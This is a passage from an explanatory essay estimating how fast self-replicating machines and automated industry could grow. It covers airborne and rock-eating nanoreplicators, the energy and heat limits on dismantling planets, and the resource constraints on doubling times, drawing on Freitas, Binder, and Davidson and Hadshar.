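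Smaller machines would copy themselves faster, but ultraviolet light would destroy them unless they carried a shield. Freitas finds that the smallest practical machine would have a radius of 275 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), most of it graphite shielding, and would copy itself in about 46 minutes.

Growth would slow when the machines began to shade one another. That happens once their combined cross-section equals the area of the Earth, at a total mass of 3.7×10¹¹ kg for the smallest machines. Freitas calculates that a single machine could multiply to this mass in two days, if wind did not delay its spread. About 37% of direct sunlight would still get through at that point, because randomly scattered machines overlap, though Freitas treats it as complete darkness. The machines would keep adding about 140,000 tonnes a second while the light lasted, so even allowing for night, almost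 no direct sunlight would reach the ground after another day or so.

This dust would harm life without consuming it. Crops and wild plants would stop growing, and the ground below the dust would cool. The darkening would start at 370 million tonnes of dust, or 0.7 grams per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about the mass of everything people now build in four and a half days.

Daylight would run out long before the carbon in the air. Freitas estimates that the machines could keep growing for another 72 days, until they had turned all of that carbon into 8.4×10¹⁴ kg of dust. His figure for the carbon is too low because he treats carbon dioxide's share of the molecules in air as its share of the weight. Correcting this and using today's higher carbon dioxide concentration of about 430 parts per million raises the limit to about 1.5×10¹⁵ kg. The machines would begin to shade each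 other at about one four-thousandth of that mass, so the limit on carbon would not protect people.

Rain would not stop the machines either. It usually takes about a week to wash particles this small out of the lower atmosphere, and the machines could replace themselves much faster than that. But rain would help clear the air if something else stopped them from replicating.

People would have only hours to respond. Instruments can detect a 1% change in sunlight, and the dust would grow from that level to full coverage in 3.5 hours. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of full coverage, which would still leave only about 14 hours.

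Freitas proposes a defensive fleet of nanorobots that cannot copy themselves and would lower an extremely fine net through the whole atmosphere. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes and take about 24 hours to sweep the air once. A single sweep would have to be nearly perfect, because if one replicator in 100,000 escaped, the survivors could grow back to full coverage in about nine hours. He notes that a much larger net could filter all the air in about 15 minutes, but it would weigh 44 million tonnes and someone would have to build it before the attack.

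### Machines on bare rock

Some bacteria and lichens grow on rock and slowly dissolve it. Machines that did the same could use its silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen, so they would hardly run short of material. They would depend on sunlight for energy. Some bacteria get energy by oxidising the iron in rock, but this yields only 0.75 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 16 for burning sugar, and most surface rock has little left to oxidise.

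Freitas assumes that the machines cover all the Earth's land and turn 30% of the sunlight into useful power for eight hours a day. That gives them 6×10¹⁵ watts, enough to build 60,000 tonnes of machines a second, about 60 times the rate at which people build. In seven months they would match the mass of everything humans have built, and in 2.6 years they would match Freitas's figure for all living matter. By then they would have converted roughly the top centimetre of the land.

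A thicker layer of machines would take longer to copy itself. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, a layer one micrometre thick could copy itself in about 80 minutes, while a layer one centimetre thick would need 19 months. The machines would therefore cover the land early, and the layer would thicken for most of the 2.6 years. If they also covered soil and leaves, plants would lose their light near the start.

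| Habitat | Energy source | What limits growth | Copying time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | Methane | Energy | About 17 minutes (assumed) | 1–2×10¹⁴ kg, or roughly 10¹⁶ kg with oxygen from the surface |
| Air | Sunlight | Light, and finally carbon | 46 minutes for the smallest machines | 1.5×10¹⁵ kg, with fast growth ending at 3.7×10¹¹ kg |
| Rock | Sunlight | Light | 80 minutes at first, lengthening to 19 months | No clear limit on material, but at most 60,000 tonnes a second |

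### Digging into a planet

Machines that dug below the surface would have no sunlight for power. Radioactive elements in ordinary rock release less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas says nanomachines typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machine. Heat flowing up from the interior would also supply far too little power, even though the rock itself becomes too hot for the machines as they go deeper. At a depth of about 120 km, only 2% of the way to the centre of the Earth, it would reach 2,000 K, which Freitas considers the most that a nanorobot could withstand.

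*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nanorobots could not consume a planet even if every part of them worked perfectly. One reason it gives is that a machine needs a more or less fixed mix of elements, but the mix available varies from place to place. Rocky planets contain mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, while the outer layers of icy moons contain mostly hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Composition also varies within a planet, so a machine designed for the average composition of Mars might land on a plain of nearly pure silica, or on polar ice, and lack most of what it needed.

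Machines made mainly of carbon would leave almost all of the Earth unused. Freitas estimates that the crust contains about 10¹⁹ kg of carbon down to a depth of 50 km, about 10,000 times as much as living things contain. That is enough to make only 2–5×10¹⁹ kg of the diamond-like machines he describes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's mass.

The post's other argument concerns energy. It rules out chemical fuel because rock has almost none to give, and fission because uranium is too thinly spread. Fusion would need a reactor small enough to fit inside a nanorobot. That leaves sunlight, and Mercury offers the most favourable case, with about 9,000 watts per square metre where the Sun is overhead. Breaking a kilogram of rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules, and a cubic metre of rock weighs about 3,000 kg. Even if no energy went to waste, the digging speed would be

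speed = sunlight / (density × energy per kilogram) = 9,000 / (3,000 × 10⁷) = 3×10⁻⁷ metres per second

That is about a millimetre an hour, or 9.5 metres a year. Half the planet is always dark and much of the rest receives slanting light, so the average over the whole surface is a quarter as fast. At that average rate, machines would take about a million years to reach the centre of Mercury. On Earth, where sunlight averages about 340 watts per square metre, they would dig 36 cm a year and need nearly 18 million years. These figures exclude the energy needed to build new machines or lift the material away.

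### Replies to the planet-eating argument

A commenter on *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* wrote that one machine could carry instructions for many designs, since storing data takes few resources, and build whichever suited the local ground. The author replied that nobody knows how to build complex molecules from mostly silicon and oxygen, without hydrogen or nitrogen. This is a serious problem for a machine that works like a cell, but less so for one made of hard minerals such as sapphire, which contains only aluminium and oxygen. Such a machine would still need the right trace elements, so adaptable designs would reduce the shortage but not end it.

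Another reader gave a better reply, that nanorobots could multiply at first and then build large mines, power stations and transport systems, which need not copy themselves. Acorns are a natural example. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, describes an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram.

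*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* largely accepts this, and already says that nanorobots would need roads, trucks and factories to move materials around. Its argument therefore rules out a thin film of identical nanorobots eating its way downward, but not a mixed industry that nanorobots started. That industry could ship materials to where they were scarce and collect sunlight in space instead of relying on what reaches the ground.

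### The energy needed to take the Earth apart

Taking a planet apart means lifting every piece of it out of reach of the gravity of the rest. For a sphere of uniform density, the energy required is

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For the Earth this gives about 2×10³² joules, according to Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?*. It works out at 37.5 megajoules per kilogram, nearly four times the energy needed to break the rock into its elements.

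The sunlight that reaches the Earth, 1.75×10¹⁷ watts, would take about 40 million years to supply that much energy. Human industry, at 20 terawatts, would take about 350 billion years. The Sun's whole output, 3.8×10²⁶ watts, would supply it in about a week, but the Earth intercepts only one part in two billion of that. In principle, a population that was already using all the sunlight on Earth could double another 31 times if it could collect the rest in space.

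In *SPACE*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bradbury (1999) proposed starting with Mercury. Machines would mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, where electromagnetic launchers would throw more material into space for more collectors. He thought nanotechnology could complete the job in 11 days. The same collectors could then supply the power to dismantle the Earth.

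Growth in space is possible because the area that collects light increases with every launch, while a planet's surface doesn't. Sandberg works this out on his blog in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*. If each square metre of collector supplies k watts and a new square metre costs x joules, then

time = (x/k) × ln(final area / starting area)

Sandberg assumes collectors that weigh one kilogram and supply 300 watts per square metre, made from material that takes about 40 megajoules per kilogram to lift from the Earth. Each square metre would collect that much energy in 37 hours. A few hundred square metres of collectors could grow into a shell around the Sun in 78 days. He adds that moving the collectors into position would take about a year, and that his more cautious estimate for a shell made from Mercury is 40 years.

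The builders might not need a planet. Drexler pointed out to Sandberg that a collector weighing 0.78 grams per square metre would hover, because the pressure of sunlight would balance the Sun's gravity. A shell that thin would weigh about 2.2×10²⁰ kg, less than a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt.

### Heat again

Collecting more power does not help machines on the ground shed heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an online essay, calculates that if all the Sun's output went to Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Most of Mercury's rock and iron melts at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at about 4,000 K.

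The essay assumes that half the energy goes into lifting material and the other half becomes heat. Lifting all of Mercury's material takes 1.8×10³⁰ joules, so the planet would have to radiate the same amount as heat. The table applies this method to the Earth too, and ignores the gradual shrinking of both planets.

| Surface temperature | Time to dismantle Mercury | Time to dismantle the Earth |
|---|---|---|
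| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 250,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 15,000 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 3,000 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 960 years |

The essay cites Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, and concludes that the heat would add decades to millennia. Bradbury's estimate of 11 days would require far greater efficiency. To keep the surface at 2,000 K, his machines could waste no more than about one part in 28,000 of the energy they put into lifting.

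In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) replied to a critic on a mailing list who had raised the problem of heat. He admitted that he had glossed over it and suggested putting the heat into the planet, into the material leaving it, and into radiators on tall diamond towers. He also proposed boiling the planet and letting the vapour condense in space.

Storing the heat in the planet would help only briefly, because rock conducts heat so slowly that it would spread only about 25 metres down in ten years. Hot rock leaving Mercury at 2,000 K would carry away about 1 megajoule per kilogram, but lifting each kilogram takes 5.5 megajoules. Radiators would remove more heat, but to handle the Sun's full output at 2,000 K they would need more than five million times the area of Mercury's surface. Boiling the rock might work, because vapour would carry away much more heat, but a whole planet's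 worth of vapour would then have to be captured. All these ideas need enormous structures that nobody has designed. Dismantling a planet within days therefore looks implausible, but doing it over thousands of years would break no known physical law.

### The planet and its surface

Dismantling the Earth would kill everything on it long before much of the planet was gone. If half the energy became heat and the machines had to keep warming below 4 degrees, the work would take about 700 million years. An asteroid could likewise melt the crust and leave the planet uninhabitable without destroying it, according to Scientific American.

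The forum poster is right about the planet as long as the machines depend on the energy available on Earth. Like people, they would run short with nearly all of the rock still in place. But of the almost 12 million tonnes of planet beneath each square metre of the surface, people depend on only the top metre or two of soil, along with the light that falls on it. Solar-powered machines digging at the maximum rate could remove a metre of ground everywhere in three years, and less than a gram of dust in the air above each square metre would start to block the sunlight.

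## Factories that build factories and how fast they could double

A self-replicator can be as large as a whole industry. A set of mines, power stations, factories and robots counts as one if together they can make every part of a second set, even though no single machine among them can copy itself. Such an industry needs no new chemistry, because factories already make every kind of machine that factories use, but it can't yet run without people.

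### Closure

Engineers call the share of its own parts that a system can make its closure. According to Freitas and Gilbreath in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a system has full closure if it can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. It can then grow on raw materials and energy alone. Otherwise, someone outside has to supply the missing parts for every copy, and that supply limits how fast the population can grow, as the supply of iron does for plankton.

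A closure figure means little unless one knows what the machine starts from. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that completes another robot just by inserting a fuse. Copying is easy for this robot because someone else has done nearly all the work. The figure also depends on the unit of measurement. A machine that makes 98% of its own weight may make much less than 98% of its value if it can make its heavy, cheap steel frame but not its computer chips, which are light and very hard to make.

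The world economy already has full closure, but only if its workers count as part of it.

### Designs from 1980 to 2024

In 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory for the Moon. A 100-tonne "seed" would mine the lunar soil and expand until it could build a duplicate, which would take about a year. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could expect to land that much, about the mass of four Apollo landers. The design assumed 90–96% closure, meaning the factory would make that share of its own parts and get the rest, known as "vitamins", from Earth.

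Lackner and Wendt proposed a version for the desert in 1995. Their robots, called auxons, would be 10 to 30 cm long and run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up soil and carry it to ovens, and others would shape the resulting metals and silicon into solar panels and more robots. The colony would double every three to six months. Lackner and Wendt worked out how to separate the ten most common elements in desert soil, using temperatures of up to 2,300 °C. But they never specified what the robots were made of, as Freitas and Merkle point out, so their design doesn't show that the colony could make all its own parts.

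The fastest of these designs is also the smallest. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman describes the Autofac, a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kg and holds robot arms and miniature machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre would control it. Feynman starts from the time a machinist would need to build all the tools in an ordinary machine shop, which he puts at about a year. Tools a fifth of the normal size work five times as fast, because a cutter moving at the same speed has a fifth as far to go. The machine works four times as many hours as a person, but Feynman assumes it is clumsy and takes twice as long over each task:

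time = 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

This covers only the work inside the shed. Steel and electricity come from outside, as does a one-kilogram "starter pack" of electronics, wire and other parts that the Autofac can't make. Feynman imagines one Autofac becoming a billion in three years. By then the Autofacs would have built their own windmills and steel mills, but people would still have to provide the starter packs, including 500 million for the last five-week doubling. One reader objected that most of the effort in making a machine goes into such parts, not the steel. If so, Autofacs could multiply only as fast as ordinary industry could expand its output of electronics.

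Larger replicators generally take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle plotted 126 living species and nine artificial designs and found that

replication time in seconds ≈ 1.78×10⁷ × (mass in kilograms)^¼

The formula gives ten years for 100 tonnes, so NASA's team was assuming a factory ten times as fast as the trend. Freitas and Merkle also explain why nobody had built a self-replicating factory. Growing one a millionfold takes 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years at the speeds they expected. An investor would have to pay skilled operators for that whole time and would end up with an outdated factory. AI that could replace the operators would remove much of that cost.

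### Two quick estimates

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, starts from existing factories instead of designing a new kind. It assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and that the machinery is otherwise no better than today's.

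One of their methods compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value of what the factory makes:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value produced per year

In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. (The note gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make the equipment two to four times as productive, cutting that time to a year or less.

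The $5.4 trillion this method uses doesn't include the mines, power stations and railways that supply factories with ore, electricity and transport. Also, much of what manufacturers produce is food, medicine and clothing, and a food plant can't simply switch to making machine tools.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's price depends on robot makers being able to spread the cost of their factories over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to pay for themselves in one year, which would make that part of the price ten times as high. Davidson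 and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of today's price.

The summary gives a doubling time of about a year, though the appendix ends with a more cautious "order of a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

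### The fastest an economy can grow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, includes the mines and power stations in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. From both sets of tables, he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into growth. Von Neumann, who imagined the machine on the lake of parts, also worked out how to find this maximum rate.

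An economy with only two industries, steel and machines, shows how the method works. Suppose one machine can make either 10 tonnes of steel or two new machines a year, and each new machine takes 5 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy starts with 100 machines and has to divide them between the two industries.

| Machines making steel | Machines making machines | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Gain after wear |
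|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

With 90 machines making steel, most of the steel piles up unused. With only 10, most of the machine builders stand idle for lack of steel. The even split wastes nothing and adds 90 machines for every 100, a growth rate of 0.9 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, growth compounds continuously and

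doubling time = 0.693 / growth rate

which gives 0.77 years, or about nine months. For many industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the part that other industries use up, such as the steel in a machine, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Von Neumann's maximum is the highest g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

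Binder begins with free labour and adds one cost at a time. In his main case, factories run day and night, pausing for maintenance, at the rate US plants report they could reach in an emergency.

| Costs included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time at today's working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 14 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months | 15 months |
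| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months | 18 months |
| Owners also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 36 months |

Replacing the workers costs little. Binder assumes a robot body priced at $30,000, which would do $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. He also assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of about 130 workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker. In the fastest-growing economy, robot makers account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%.

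The figure for computers is the less certain of the two because it depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. Binder also considers a case where robots and computing both cost ten times as much, which lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 before he adds the other costs. Computing needs at the top of the range could slow growth further, until computing became cheap enough to offset them.

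Delays matter because a growing economy has to commit materials before it can use what they become. If each machine in the two-industry example takes six months to install, the machines entering service today were built when the economy was smaller. The growth rate then satisfies

g = e^(−g/2) − 0.1

and falls from 0.9 to 0.63, so doubling takes 13 months instead of nine. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. That is fast but not unheard of, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

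At his result of 0.59 a year, the industry would double every 1.2 years. Human-made mass has recently doubled every 20 to 25 years, so this industry would grow roughly 20 times as fast. The forum poster's "just as quickly" is therefore wrong for factories, even if they eventually run short of the same things.

Binder's figure agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the agreement offers limited support because Davidson and Hadshar credit him with helping to suggest their capital-to-output method, and both calculations use American data. His check on other industrial countries provides better support. With free labour and today's working hours, the maximum growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of between one and two years. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

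### Workers who can't be manufactured

Factories can already reproduce themselves this quickly, but the economy takes decades to double because each new machine needs someone to run it. Suppose the two-industry economy has 100 operators, one for each machine. After a year it has 90 extra machines and nobody to operate them. The owners would do better to replace what wears out and turn the rest of their output into things people want.

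Real economies do much the same. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter article for general readers, Binder writes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once robots can do the work, factories can make workers along with everything else, so extra machines become worth building. The economists Trammell and Korinek use a more general argument and similarly find that automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if machines did no research.

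An economy takes time to switch to its fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would have to reach 17%. The second part of Binder's series models the change while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. With factories running around the clock, half of output reinvested and building delays of six months, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. In a simpler version where new factories start work without delay, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The one-year doubling time therefore applies once industry has reorganised, several years after full automation begins.

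### How close robots are

All these figures assume that AI can do all the work production requires. According to Binder, by August 2026 robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. These robots are a long way from running a steel mill or building a power station unaided.

The machinery is probably not the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Robots are also getting cheaper, and the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

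The difficulty is controlling a machine through a job that keeps changing. A reader of Feynman's essay who had worked for a company trying to automate such jobs gave as examples changing worn cutting tips and clearing tangled metal shavings. He wrote that nobody had a robot in use that could do these things, so factories still needed people for them.

Binder expects that AI able to do all remote office work could also operate robots, because that work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. In August he thought AI was not yet close to that level, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed. By then, however, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. If thinking is automated well before manual work, Davidson and Hadshar expect a period in which AI directs human workers.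 They guess that better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. This would be a one-time gain, not self-replication, because the number of workers would still be fixed.

The calculations therefore don't show whether or when an industrial explosion will happen. Vasco Grilo made this criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. He thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder would partly agree, since he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

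### Could doubling take weeks?

Factories usually get cheaper to build as people build more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before each halving of their cost, which would let them multiply twice as fast. If it takes three doublings, the middle of that range, and the first few doublings take a year each, then the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. After a little over five years there would be 512 times as many robots, and they would be doubling every six or seven weeks.

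The series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to six years if it continues indefinitely. Growth would then be infinitely fast, so something has to stop the acceleration sooner. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the limit. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and both have brains that control fairly complicated behaviour. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

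The speed at which rats multiply is weak evidence about factories. Rats eat proteins and fats that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start from ore. Duckweed, a small floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and carbon dioxide and can double in a few days, but it takes up minerals already dissolved in water and doesn't build anything like a steel mill. Animals and plants show that physics permits fast, complex replicators, but they don't show that engineers can turn an industry into one.

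Binder reaches a more modest figure by looking at methods that industry already uses or once used. In the third part of his series, he removes the offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments that exist only for human workers. He also replaces long-lasting equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Together these changes give a doubling time of four to eight months. Removing what only people need is the best-supported change and the one Binder is most confident of. Some of his figures for cheaper equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

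Construction time becomes more of an obstacle as growth speeds up. If the machines in the two-industry example became twice as productive, growth without delays would rise from 0.9 to 1.9 a year. With a six-month installation delay, it would rise only from 0.63 to 1.07. An industry that doubled in weeks would need factories that took days to build, or much smaller ones. In a comment on Binder's essay, Feynman argued for miniature factories that would multiply first and then build full-sized equipment, though he admitted that ovens and electric motors don't shrink well.

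### Parts that are hard to make

In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (July 2026), Peter Marinko disputes the idea that closure of 90% or more is nearly enough. He argues that the missing few percent are the hardest parts, including computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Nearly all electrical insulation is plastic, made by a petrochemical industry that depends on carbon concentrated by ancient life. Furnaces are a similar problem because their heat-resistant linings have to be made in a furnace.

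Marinko was writing about probes that would copy themselves from asteroids, far from any other industry. His objection is strong against the lunar factory, and it also applies to the Autofac, because the starter pack contains the electronics. It is much weaker against an industry that grows out of the present one, which already has furnaces, oil refineries and chip plants. A large replicator is slower than a small one but can reach full closure far more easily.

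Binder's calculation treats the United States as a closed economy, although American industry relies on imported chips, many of them from Taiwan. A single country that automated its factories might therefore be unable to make everything those factories need, even though the world as a whole can.

Chips could also limit the pace. A commenter on Binder's first essay argued that chip production is so complex and slow to expand that it might not be able to double every year, however much money went into it. Binder, who said he hadn't examined the question in detail, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that building more chip plants could compensate for long construction times. His answer works better for an industry that has had years to adjust than for the first few doublings, when a shortage of one small part could delay the rest of production.

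### Wear and repair

Marinko also warns that "replication must outrun degradation". This may be the hardest requirement for a probe that travels for tens of thousands of years, but a factory on Earth meets it if it makes machines faster than they wear out. American industrial equipment loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings lose 2–4%, and Binder's growth rates already allow for this. In the two-industry example, growth would stop only if wear destroyed all the machines every year.

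Running machines day and night could wear them out faster. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, his main growth rates would fall by about 0.025 a year, which adds less than a month to the doubling time. Marinko's warning would matter more for small machines that are hard to repair. Feynman expects an Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out, but nobody has built one to test this.

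### Tasks that stay human

Some jobs may be hard to automate for a long time. Binder argues that people freed from automated jobs could do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed a human, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That growth would take a little over four doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years per doubling. Binder expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

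The argument assumes that any worker can take up any remaining task. If the last tasks took years to learn, such as repairing chip-making equipment, the shortage would come sooner. If AI never learned them, growth would slow to whatever pace human labour allowed.

Another reader of Binder's first essay asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Most of the output of a fast-growing industry is machinery for other factories, so growth depends on owners wanting more factories rather than on people wanting more cars. Governments competing for military power might want them badly, while owners who preferred comfort could stop expanding at any size. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months.

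### Laws against it

Governments could forbid unstaffed factories or limit their number. Binder thinks such rules would slow growth but not prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have a much larger industry. Every country would have to agree to the rules, and any country could become far richer within a few years by breaking them.

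He may underestimate how easily governments could enforce one. Mines, steel mills and power stations are hard to hide, and an industry that depends on chips from a few plants has an obvious weak point. Governments can also act quickly when they see a danger. In 2026 the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

Such rules would be harder to keep in place than to introduce. If two equal countries can each double their output every year, the one that starts two years earlier will produce four times as much as the other, including weapons. A government that doubted its rival's promises would have little time to find out whether they were being kept.

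## What a self-replicating industry would run short of first

An industry no longer limited by human labor would still burn the same fuels and mine the same metals as people do now, from the same deposits. The forum claim is therefore most likely to hold for these resources.

### Oil, gas and coal

Oil would run short early. Companies have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and today's technology could recover about 1,500 billion more, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, roughly 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and machines that exist today. Quadrupling them means building three more sets, which would take about 1,500 billion barrels, or all the oil that today's technology could recover.

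The oil would probably run out before that, because trucks, aircraft and chemical plants would go on using it during construction. Including this use, Binder estimates that the first extra set would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. At that rate, the oil would run out when industry reached two and a half to three times its present size. That is less than two doublings, or about two years at Binder's main estimate of 1.2 years per doubling. Kerogen, a solid that yields oil when heated, might provide another 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, but that would not be enough for one further doubling.

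One reader objected that companies already make oil from coal and gas, and that smelting and power generation use little oil. Binder replied that his limit describes today's production methods and that industry has plenty of substitutes. If so, running out of oil would raise costs without stopping growth.

Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula for how long a stock lasts when its use grows steadily gives about 11 years for the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium combined if energy demand grew as fast as Binder's industry, compared with 115 years at 3% growth. By the end of those 11 years, the industry would be using 600 times as much energy as people use now.

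Coal makes up nine-tenths of that energy. Burning all of it would release about 16 times as much carbon dioxide as the air now contains, so the climate would become unliveable long before the coal ran out.

Giving up fossil fuels would slow the industry's growth. Ignoring construction delays, Binder's automated economy doubles in just under 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage, using projected costs for 2030. Another reader pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage won't last through the night, so solar power with enough batteries would be slower still unless someone found a much cheaper way to build it.

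### Metals from poorer ore

Poorer ore means more rock to dig and crush, so Binder assumes that ore half as rich takes twice as much mining equipment per tonne of metal. He multiplies the equipment that mines need in his model of the American economy and recalculates how fast the whole economy could grow. The table converts his results into doubling times in months. With no change to mining, the economy doubles in 10.6 months.

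| Mines or wells that need more equipment | Twice as much | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Coal | 10.6 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Oil and gas | 11.4 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 35.7 |
| All mining and drilling | 12.0 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 50.1 |

Metal mines are such a small part of the economy that even a 20-fold increase in their equipment hardly slows growth. Oil and gas wells matter much more, which is another reason for a fast-growing industry to switch to electricity.

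Mining a tonne of metal would realistically take well under 20 times as much equipment as it does now, at least at first. The copper ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper. Binder assumes that nearly all the 800 million tonnes of copper mined so far is still in use, so an economy twice as large would need another 800 million tonnes. Miners would then be working ore with about 0.37% copper, which takes 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would contain 0.15% copper and take 3.3 times as much equipment. At that size, nickel would take about four times as much equipment per tonne, and iron only 1.4 times.

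Dysprosium is harder to obtain. Manufacturers add it to the strong magnets in electric motors so the magnets keep working when hot, and a robot industry would need a great many motors. It occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals, so miners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. An economy ten times as large would need about seven times as much equipment per tonne. Ordinary ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium but are only about a tenth as strong.

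Binder's figures stop at an economy ten times larger, which his industry would reach in about four years. Copper becomes much harder to get soon afterwards. Below a concentration of roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If copper use kept pace with a 500-fold expansion, the industry would need 400 billion tonnes. That is about 70 times the 5 to 6 billion tonnes that geologists think all deposits contain, including undiscovered ones.

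The industry would have to replace most of its copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 30% larger than those with copper. The extra size is a modest drawback, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

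Even iron ore would run short eventually. Binder calls iron unconstrained at any plausible scale, which is reasonable for an economy ten times today's size. But at 500 times today's output, mines would dig up 1,250 billion tonnes of iron ore a year, more than the known resources of a little over 800 billion tonnes. Miners would then have to use ordinary rock, which contains about 5% iron, compared with 30–65% in ore. Processing 6 to 13 times as much rock per tonne of iron would slow growth but not end it.

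### Gold from ordinary rock

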